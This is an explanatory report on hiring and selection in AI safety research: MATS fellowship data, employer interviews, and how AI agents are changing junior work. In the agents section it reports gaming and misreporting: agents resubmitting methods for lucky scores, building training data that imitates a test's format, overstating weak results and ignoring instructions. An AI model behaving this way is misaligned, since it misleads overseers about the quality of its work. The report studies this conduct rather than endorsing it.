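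The ratings also fall within a narrow range. In MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the average was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten in each of four cohorts, and the middle half of fellows in each cohort were within two points of one another. Mentors may differ by nearly as much in what they mean by a 7. This noise limits how well any application can predict ratings. Even a perfect measure of ability could have a correlation with the ratings of at most √*R*, where *R* is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between fellows. If *R* is one-half, the limit is 0.71, and a perfect measure would explain 50% of the variation.

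Real applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the three cohorts' ratings. MATS's text gives "<25%" for every cohort, which contradicts the table for two of them but may be closer to the truth. With so few fellows, a statistical model can match the ratings partly by luck. On average, *k* useless features explain *k*/(*n* − 1) of the variation among *n* people. The models seem to have used five features for cohort 7 and nine for each of the others, so luck alone would produce about 9%, 14% and 17%. The standard correction reduces the three results to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%.

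No single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* found that the reviewers' score for an applicant's publication record was the most consistent predictor, because it was linked both to mentors' ratings and to publishing after the programme. The link with later publications is not surprising, since people who have published before know how to do it. References were less predictive. In cohort 9, fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation got slightly higher ratings, but MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that knowing the type of referee did not improve predictions beyond the reviewers' scores.

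Cohort 9 was also the first for which MATS reviewed some applications centrally instead of leaving them all to the streams. The share of fellows with an average rating of 8 or more rose from 25% in cohort 8 to 40% in cohort 9. MATS sees no clear improvement in this, but a rise of 15 points, with a margin of error of about 13, is more than chance would usually produce. Better selection may not be the cause, since the mentors and projects also changed.

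### How this compares with ordinary hiring

Employers in other fields don't predict performance much better. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues reviewed decades of research on how well hiring methods predict job performance, which most of the studies measured by supervisors' ratings. They estimated a correlation of 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers by a fixed standard. The correlations were 0.33 for work samples, 0.31 for tests of general mental ability and 0.07 for years of experience. Structured interviews, the best single method, therefore explain about 18% of the variation in performance (0.42²).

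Range restriction was the main point of dispute in that review too. Researchers can use the formula in reverse to estimate what a correlation would have been among all applicants, and many had done so for years. The usual estimate for mental ability had been about 0.5. Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers had often assumed the range narrowed more than it did. Anyone who defends MATS's coding test by appealing to range restriction therefore has to show how much the range narrowed.

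MATS still tests programming. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, all applicants take a 20-minute reasoning test, and some empirical applicants then take a three-to-five-hour coding assessment, which may differ from the test in the table. Empirical applicants may also take a test of research taste, which MATS tried out in summer 2026. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that this test predicted mentors' choices about as well as the composite did, with an AUC of around 0.63. Some high scorers had cheated, and mentors rarely ranked them.

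In its call for autumn 2026, MATS described its standardised assessments as measuring "the skills most predictive of success". For the research-taste test, the published figures cover only whether applicants were selected. When the analysis appeared in May, MATS did not yet have ratings for the summer 2026 fellows. Those ratings would allow the first direct comparison of test scores with the quality of fellows' work, though only for people who got in.

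## What hiring managers and career changers report

Employers face the same problem as MATS, but few publish their application records. Most of what outsiders know about hiring decisions comes from interviews, including two rounds that MATS conducted.

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff spoke to 31 people for 30 minutes to two hours each. The results appeared that May in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues. For an update, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025.

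Both reports combine their interviewees' answers, so they are useful for learning the reasons employers give but can't show how common each reason is. The 2024 interviewees spoke anonymously, and the report gives their "collective, distilled consensus", so readers can't tell how many of the 31 held a given view. It's also unclear how many of them hire anyone. The report lists senior researchers, organisation leaders, social scientists, strategists, funders and policy experts, but Ryan Kidd, who managed the project, later described the interviewees on the podcast Into AI Safety as leaders or hiring managers at the major AI safety labs. Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study". He conducted and analysed all the interviews himself, and MATS chose which organisations to approach.

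### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

The 2024 report divides people who work on safety research into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next experiment. The main example is Ethan Perez, whose advice on fast experiments many newcomers read. Connectors link experiments to theory and create new research agendas, as Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris have done. Amplifiers know enough to do useful research but contribute most by managing people and projects or explaining the work to others.

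On a larger version of the flattery project, a connector might argue that flattery is an early form of more dangerous deception, and plan a year of experiments to test this. Iterators would run the experiments. An amplifier would notice that two iterators were building the same test. The types aren't strict, and yams and colleagues say that experienced researchers are often hard to classify.

| Who is hiring or funding | Whom they wanted most in 2024 | Reason |
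|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators, then amplifiers | A long backlog of experiments |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators, then machine-learning engineers | The founder is usually a connector who already has an agenda |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers, then iterators | Someone has to manage the new staff |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators, then connectors | They preferred proposals within a few promising directions |

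Universities also wanted iterators most, but they valued connectors more than the companies and small organisations did.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that managers were the team's most important hire at the time, and that the report undervalued research engineers. One of the report's authors replied that each manager lets a team take on another five to ten iterators. A team can therefore need a manager most urgently and still hire far more iterators than managers. The author added that many interviewees had asked for about fifty iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them, and only one or two connectors. The table is probably a better guide to the number of openings than to their importance.

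Hiring demand from existing organisations is a poor guide to the value of new ideas. One reader compared asking these organisations about connectors to asking companies how many chief executives they want. Connectors often start their own organisations, and the report deliberately says little about founders. But employers also had doubts about many of the connectors they met. One interviewee complained of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

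In late 2025 employers still wanted iterators, but most technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. Such forecasts have no track record yet. The 2024 interviewees had disagreed in their predictions, and when a reader asked how well the first report held up, Teichman said MATS hadn't formally checked.

### Too few people to supervise newcomers

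According to Teichman's report, employers turn away talented people, even when they have money to hire, because a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Once senior staff have no time left, employers look for people who can choose their own questions and contribute immediately. Hiring the wrong person is especially harmful because it takes up senior staff's limited time.

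Employers therefore want strong evidence that someone can work independently. According to MATS, they trust the word of a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than credentials, interviews or even papers. The flattery researcher's paper might show that her study was sound. Her supervisor could also say whether testing cases where users correct real mistakes was her idea or his.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of published sources, projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026, though this figure relies on research that was still unpublished and may include some policy fellows. The September 2025 count found about 620 full-time technical staff in the whole field. If 150 of them could each take on two newcomers a year, there would be room for 300.

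The shortage may be partly one of managers. MATS began its 2024 interviews to test the claim that the field mainly lacks research leaders, and found it only partly true. The claim held mostly for mid-sized organisations, and even there, skill with people often mattered more than original ideas. According to the 2026 review, a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher.

Supervision doesn't limit hiring everywhere. Some large organisations told Teichman they could have absorbed more people but couldn't get the posts approved. Frontier companies also give their existing engineers many of the jobs that involve building safety measures into products. The work requires reducing harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and these engineers already know the company's systems. A reference from a fellowship mentor is unlikely to make up for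 an outside applicant's lack of that knowledge.

### Other employers' accounts

MATS has a stake in these findings. It runs a fellowship that supplies employers with references from known researchers, and it uses its report to argue that fellowships play a "crucial role" in hiring and to appeal for donations. Its conclusion would be more convincing if people with nothing to gain agreed, but most of the other sources have interests of their own.

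BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers most wanted people who could lead work independently. The employers accepted a strong record from outside the field if the applicant also cared about AI risk. BlueDot recommends its own free 30-hour course as the way to get started.

*Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes how the London nonprofit Arcadia Impact hired for a new alignment team. Draganov, the research lead, was at LASR Labs, a fellowship Arcadia runs, when Arcadia brought him in to help start the team. Arcadia paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal, then graded the proposals anonymously. Draganov thinks the proposals and references would have measured research ability about as well without the interviews, which mostly helped him judge fit. His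 account is more specific than anything in MATS's interviews, but he was judging his own hires after a few months, without knowing how the people he rejected would have done.

80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people running organisations in the field, and their answers were more encouraging. *Survey results* (80,000 Hours, 2025) ranks BlueDot's courses first among the programmes they recommended, the Talos Fellowship second and MATS third. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) adds that several thought a course or fellowship could give a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, enough background to get hired. They excluded technical research roles, so they may not disagree with MATS about researchers. They also urged applicants to publish projects and writing, which gives employers something to judge when nobody they know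 can vouch for the applicant.

Some employers rely more on tests than on references. METR evaluates candidates "primarily through work tests", according to its advert for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. Personal connections can still influence who applies. For another post, *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, METR offered a $21,000 bonus to anyone who referred a successful candidate.

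### What experienced career changers encountered

In a separate set of interviews from 2026, 18 experienced professionals described trying to enter AI safety, and seven organisation leaders and recruiters gave the employers' view. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in fields such as technology, law, government and healthcare. Most were looking for jobs in operations, management, policy or communications. Many had volunteered after the interviewers published an article about obstacles to entering the field, so people who had faced obstacles had more reason to take part.

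One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews and a work trial. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know about the earlier work. Seven of the professionals eventually felt unable to keep trying.

Candidates at every stage often heard little or nothing about why they were rejected. Employers' workload explains some of this. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Reading them for five minutes each would take about 56 hours, and spending ten minutes on feedback for each applicant would take another 112. At least one organisation has tried sending the same general comments to everyone rejected at the same stage.

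Nine candidates said they didn't know which signals employers looked for, and three organisations admitted they had difficulty judging credentials from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side said that some questions meant to test applicants' values in practice rewarded attending the right events or knowing the community's vocabulary. Applicants' use of AI has also made CVs less trustworthy, which gives employers another reason to rely on recommendations from colleagues. One recruiter described interviewing people who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their own CVs.

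Applicants for research jobs also face long hiring processes and a lack of feedback. The undergraduate spent 60 hours on fellowship applications, and the machine-learning engineer was rejected repeatedly over more than three years, mostly without explanation. Researchers have less trouble showing employers their skills, because a programmer can present a working experiment, while a lawyer has nothing that a team of researchers can assess so easily. Candidates also complained about interviewers who knew little about their profession. That should be rarer when researchers interview other researchers, though a statistician or a physicist might still run into it.

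### Whether the two accounts fit together

In 2024, yams and colleagues reported that organisations often successfully hired amplifiers with little previous exposure to AI safety. By 2026, many people who seemed to fit that description couldn't get into the field. A shortage of supervisors can't fully explain this, because someone who has managed teams for 15 years should need less supervision than a recent graduate.

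Employers may have had good reasons to hesitate. An experienced manager still has to learn what the researchers are doing, and opinions differ on how long that takes. In an earlier round of interviews by the same team, one organisation described hiring a senior professional with no AI safety experience who learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. Others disagreed about whether someone who manages researchers could learn the background that quickly. The doubt is greater for a research post, because a software engineer with 15 years' experience may write excellent code and still need help choosing experiments.

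A simple calculation shows how trusting references can make sense for an employer and still exclude good outsiders. Suppose 30% of applicants with strong CVs can work independently. If a favourable signal appears for a share *a* of those who can and a share *b* of those who can't, the chance that an applicant who has it can work independently is

0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*)

The figures in this table are invented.

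| Evidence besides the CV | *a* | *b* | Chance the applicant can work independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30% |
| Praise from an unknown professor | 95% | 85% | 32% |
| Endorsement from a trusted colleague | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Pass in an anonymous work test | 70% | 20% | 60% |

The professor's praise adds almost nothing because he praises nearly everyone. One of MATS's interviewees also complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant". An employer who wants better than even odds, and who doesn't use a test, will consider only applicants with an endorsement. That policy is reasonable for someone who doesn't have the capacity to supervise a bad hire. But about one in ten of the people it turns away could have done the job. The employer will never find out who they were, and they make up a fifth of all the capable applicants. In this example, a work test gives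 an outsider nearly the same chance as an endorsement would.

The most obvious way to get an endorsement is a fellowship, but many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to the 2026 review. Programmes have so little time to read each application that they may reject good people more or less at random. If employers then rely on references from those programmes, the same people will be at a disadvantage when they apply for jobs.

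If a shortage of supervision is the main limit on hiring juniors, an employer that recruits two more senior researchers should start taking on juniors, including people it doesn't know. An employer limited mainly by familiarity would keep choosing people it knows, even for jobs that need little supervision. The interviews didn't cover any employer for long enough to show which explanation is right. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours said that roughly half the people hired for roles in its headhunting searches had never been in its database. Good candidates therefore exist outside that database, but the employers may still have known them through colleagues.

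### Proposed remedies and the evidence for them

Teichman's interviewees proposed that mentors rate every fellow on the same qualities, such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers could then compare fellows whose mentors they don't know. MATS already collects separate ratings, but its own analysis found that they mostly reflect one overall impression, so an employer might learn little more from four scores than from one. Mentors would also have to use the scale in the same way, and someone would need to check whether highly rated fellows went on to do well in their jobs. Even a reliable assessment would help only people who had already got a fellowship.

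Some employers wanted four-week work trials designed purely to identify good hires. They thought these trials could screen four or five times as many people as current fellowships, though they would produce less research. Other interviewees thought that even three-month projects were too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. A four-week trial can show whether someone writes usable code and gets on with the team, but it may not show what they would do after their first idea failed. It also takes up senior staff's time, which is already scarce.

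The best evidence for trials and tests still comes from research on ordinary hiring, where work samples predicted job performance moderately well. METR uses both, but its description of its hiring process includes no figures on how well they work. At MATS, applicants who exceeded expectations on the research-taste test were about four times as likely to be ranked by a mentor as those who fell below expectations, though this measures selection rather than later work. More people can take a test that lasts a few hours than a month-long trial. Arcadia's test cost about $10,000 in payments for 50 people, and applicants could finish it in an evening without giving up a job.

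Fellows could also practise on large, shared codebases, learning to navigate existing code, submit changes for review and coordinate with other engineers. The need seems real, since the 2024 report says that many developers would "risk drowning" in the code of a company like Anthropic. The interviewees reported no results from this kind of training. The training might help most with research engineering jobs, since companies fill so many of the production jobs internally.

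The 2026 review suggests cheaper changes for people who narrowly miss a place. Programmes could tell them how close they came, point them to similar fellowships that are still open and, with their consent, share their applications with other organisations. Another programme could then let them skip its first round.

None of this is much help to someone who can't afford to leave a well-paid job for a fellowship. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that it is unreasonable to expect established professionals to take a large pay cut for three months with no promise of work afterwards. It recommends that organisations find such people through their past work and approach them directly. That would spare candidates the application process, but employers would first have to learn to judge work done outside AI safety.

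## How AI agents are changing the work given to newcomers

Someone hired now will do different work from someone hired three years ago. AI agents now write code, run experiments and look for fixes, much of which supervisors used to give to junior researchers. Two teams that tested agents in the summer of 2026 set them very different tasks and got very different results.

### Agents that search for mitigations

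Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to train specific failures out of small open-weight models. The ten failures included flattery, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, four agents first surveyed earlier research. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five read the survey and a shared leaderboard, wrote a short paper on its method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and received a score. The other agents could read the result and reuse the code.

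On each public test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (treated score − untreated score) / (1 − untreated score)

If a method raised the rate at which a chatbot kept its correct answers from 60% to 90%, it closed 75% of the gap to 100% (0.3/0.4). Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests by taking their geometric mean, so a method that left even one score unimproved got zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

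The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the best method also beat the untreated model on a test the agents had never seen. Most of the gains persisted in conversations run with Petri and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods for the same tests. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

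Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers handed in their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs after every score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's other abilities. A researcher who could have run the idea once might have noticed the damage and fixed it.

The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure, which favours lucky scores. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will be about 8 points too high on average, compared with about 3 points for the best of four human ideas. Luck of that size couldn't produce the 65-point gap on deception, but it could determine which side comes out ahead when the scores are close.

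In an earlier test, the human researchers could revise their methods too. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents try to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* measures success by how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%. But the agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people work in a week, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

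Agents are cheap enough to make such long searches practical. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the graphics processors. They paid researchers $150 an hour, so eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

They also ran 30 searches that began with one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, so starting with a day's thought from an experienced researcher gave no measurable benefit.

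People still picked the failures, validated the tests and wrote the rules against shortcuts before the agents started. When agents optimised against only one test, the improvement didn't generalise. The rules mattered too, because Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a test's format.

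### Agents given an open question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents worked on research questions with no score to improve. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credits for graphics processors and full web access to answer each question and write a paper. It couldn't look up the human results because they weren't public. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

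The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small datasets that they had put together by hand or generated. They found no effect and presented that as a discovery, though their experiments were too small to rule one out.

Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed approach after that. The AI reviewers they were told to send drafts to raised many of the objections the authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment. They also exceeded the page limit and ignored instructions about how long to spend exploring.

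Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and found nearly all the same faults.

The study didn't compare the agents with newcomers. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and an Anthropic fellow gets four months and a mentor. Few junior researchers could write a NeurIPS-worthy paper alone in six days, so the rejections don't show that agents are worse than junior researchers. But both agents finished with hours left and more than half of their model credits unspent, even though their drafts had never passed their own reviews.

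### What the companies report about their own work

OpenAI and Anthropic say that agents now do a large share of their research work. The companies measured this themselves, and both benefit commercially if people believe their models are useful.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. That figure measures how long the agents ran, whether or not their work succeeded. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

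Anthropic published its own index later in September. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area.

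Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to assess AI's work. The index covers all of the company's AI development, so the share for alignment research, or for the tasks a new employee would do, could be higher or lower.

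Employees' own estimates are even less reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that the company had used in its February risk report and judged that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the public evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

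### Work that is easy to check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to expect this uneven progress. Developers can train a model on their judgement, or keep adjusting the system until its work improves, if they can tell good work from bad. Otherwise, they may reward work that only looks good.

Carlsmith thinks checking is easiest when there is a number to improve, such as how often a chatbot gives way. In what he calls normal science, researchers also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but they can test an interpretation with another experiment. In conceptual research, such as an argument about which failures will matter in future systems, people can only think and argue, and they often still disagree. Carlsmith counts much of empirical alignment research as normal science and is fairly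 optimistic about automating it. He is less confident about automating conceptual work, though he points out that it has the advantage of not having to wait for experiments to finish.

The flattery project contains all of these kinds of work, and a junior researcher would do most of it.

| Task | How she can check the result | Evidence on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Write the code that runs 1,000 conversations | Run it and read some transcripts | Kirgis and colleagues' agents did all the engineering |
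| Find training data that makes the chatbot give way less | Score the trained model on fixed tests | Chen and colleagues' agents beat untested human ideas |
| Choose tests that measure flattery properly | Compare them with people's judgements and with other tests | People chose the tests in Chen and colleagues' main experiments |
| Decide whether a weak result means the idea is wrong | Run a larger or better-designed experiment | Kirgis and colleagues' agents treated weak evidence as a finding |
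| Decide whether flattery is worth studying | Argue about it with colleagues | High-level planning is a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents write |

The evidence broadly fits Carlsmith's argument, since agents did best at the tasks near the top of the table. It isn't a clean test, because the tasks also differ in length and in how many attempts the agents had. The study with the rejected papers suggests a further obstacle, because its agents received criticism that was often correct and still failed to use it. Being able to check the work wasn't enough, although a developer might be able to train later models on such criticism.

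A quick check can also measure the wrong thing, as in the flattery test where the user was always mistaken. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a larger version of this problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that many alignment research tasks lack clear criteria, so automated work on them could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers might then believe that an unsafe system was safe.

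The tasks near the bottom of the table may not stay with people either. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice while working with Claude, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. Because Anthropic deliberately selected moments when the researcher chose poorly, the models aren't necessarily better than researchers in general. The increase is more informative, since every model was tested on the same moments.

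### Whether entry gets easier or harder

Around the turn of 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS discussed junior jobs in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. According to the show's summary, coding agents are beginning to "lower the engineering barrier". Kidd himself predicted that they would "erode away the minimum technical skills required to contribute". He also thought young people had a good chance of being unusually skilled with the newest tools because they have used them constantly.

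MATS Research interviewed hiring managers and research leads in late 2025. They expected demand for junior people who mainly carry out technical work to fall within two to five years, and demand for research taste and skill at directing AI systems to rise. They also said that senior engineers got much more out of agents than junior engineers did. Experienced engineers notice and correct an agent's bad program design, whereas junior engineers often accept it and someone has to rewrite the program later.

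The two forecasts are compatible. If agents let more people run a competent experiment, more applicants will meet the minimum, and employers will choose among them by other criteria. Kidd said much the same in the interview, and warned that iterators who didn't learn to manage people and AI systems would be left behind. He expected managers to be the most sought-after group within a year or two, whereas MATS's technical interviewees mostly expected connectors to become more valuable.

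AI agents could make judgement a larger part of a junior researcher's job. Suppose she spends seven days of a ten-day project writing code and running experiments, and three deciding what to do and what the results mean. If agents make the coding and experiments five times as fast, the project takes 3 + 7/5 = 4.4 days, and judgement's share of her time rises from 30% to 68%. Even if agents did the coding and experiments instantly, the project would still take three days.

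A team with a fixed number of projects would then need fewer than half as many people. But alignment teams have long had more ideas than staff, and Wen and colleagues say that exciting research directions far outnumber the researchers available to pursue them. A team might therefore keep everyone and run more than twice as many projects, which would give its senior researchers more than twice as many results to discuss. Many organisations already can't hire more juniors because they lack people to supervise them, and faster experiments could make that shortage worse unless juniors needed less help with each experiment.

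Newcomers may need less help from colleagues with technical problems. OpenAI says that its researchers now post fewer requests for support in one of its main internal channels, and that one team has stopped holding office hours. But a newcomer who asks an agent why her run crashed doesn't meet the colleague who would once have explained it. An Anthropic employee described each such request to an agent as "a lost bid for human collaboration". Asking colleagues for help also let newcomers become known to people who could later vouch for them.

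Agents may also take over the tasks from which people learned to judge code and experiments. Anthropic says its employees typically start with tasks that someone else has specified, then design the approach to a goal, and eventually decide which problems to work on. Claude is strongest at the first kind of task. A team that hires only people who can already judge an agent's work depends on other employers, universities or fellowships to train them.

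### Evidence from actual hiring

Forecasts predict lower demand, but there is little public evidence on whether employers have hired fewer juniors. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was growing threefold each year, and that the nonprofit FAR.AI and MATS itself were doubling. He gave no headcounts and didn't say how experienced the new people were, so these teams could have grown without adding junior posts. His figures also predate the models in both of the summer's studies.

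Employers have begun to expect skill with agents. The AI Security Institute asks for it in its job notice, and Kidd said that some companies now allow AI in coding interviews. Training programmes have also grown, and MATS's summer intake roughly doubled between 2023 and 2026. But programmes may be expanding faster than employers are hiring.

Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many people they hire at each experience level, alongside their measures of automation. A fall in junior hiring on teams that were still growing would support the interviewees' forecast, though a change in budgets or in the supply of senior applicants could also cause it.

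Some newcomers are building the agents. Chen did the August study as an Anthropic fellow, and the fellowship also supported part of Wen and colleagues' research. Zhang, Sleight and Benton's *A3* (2026), the mitigation agent that Anthropic presented in March, was another fellowship project.
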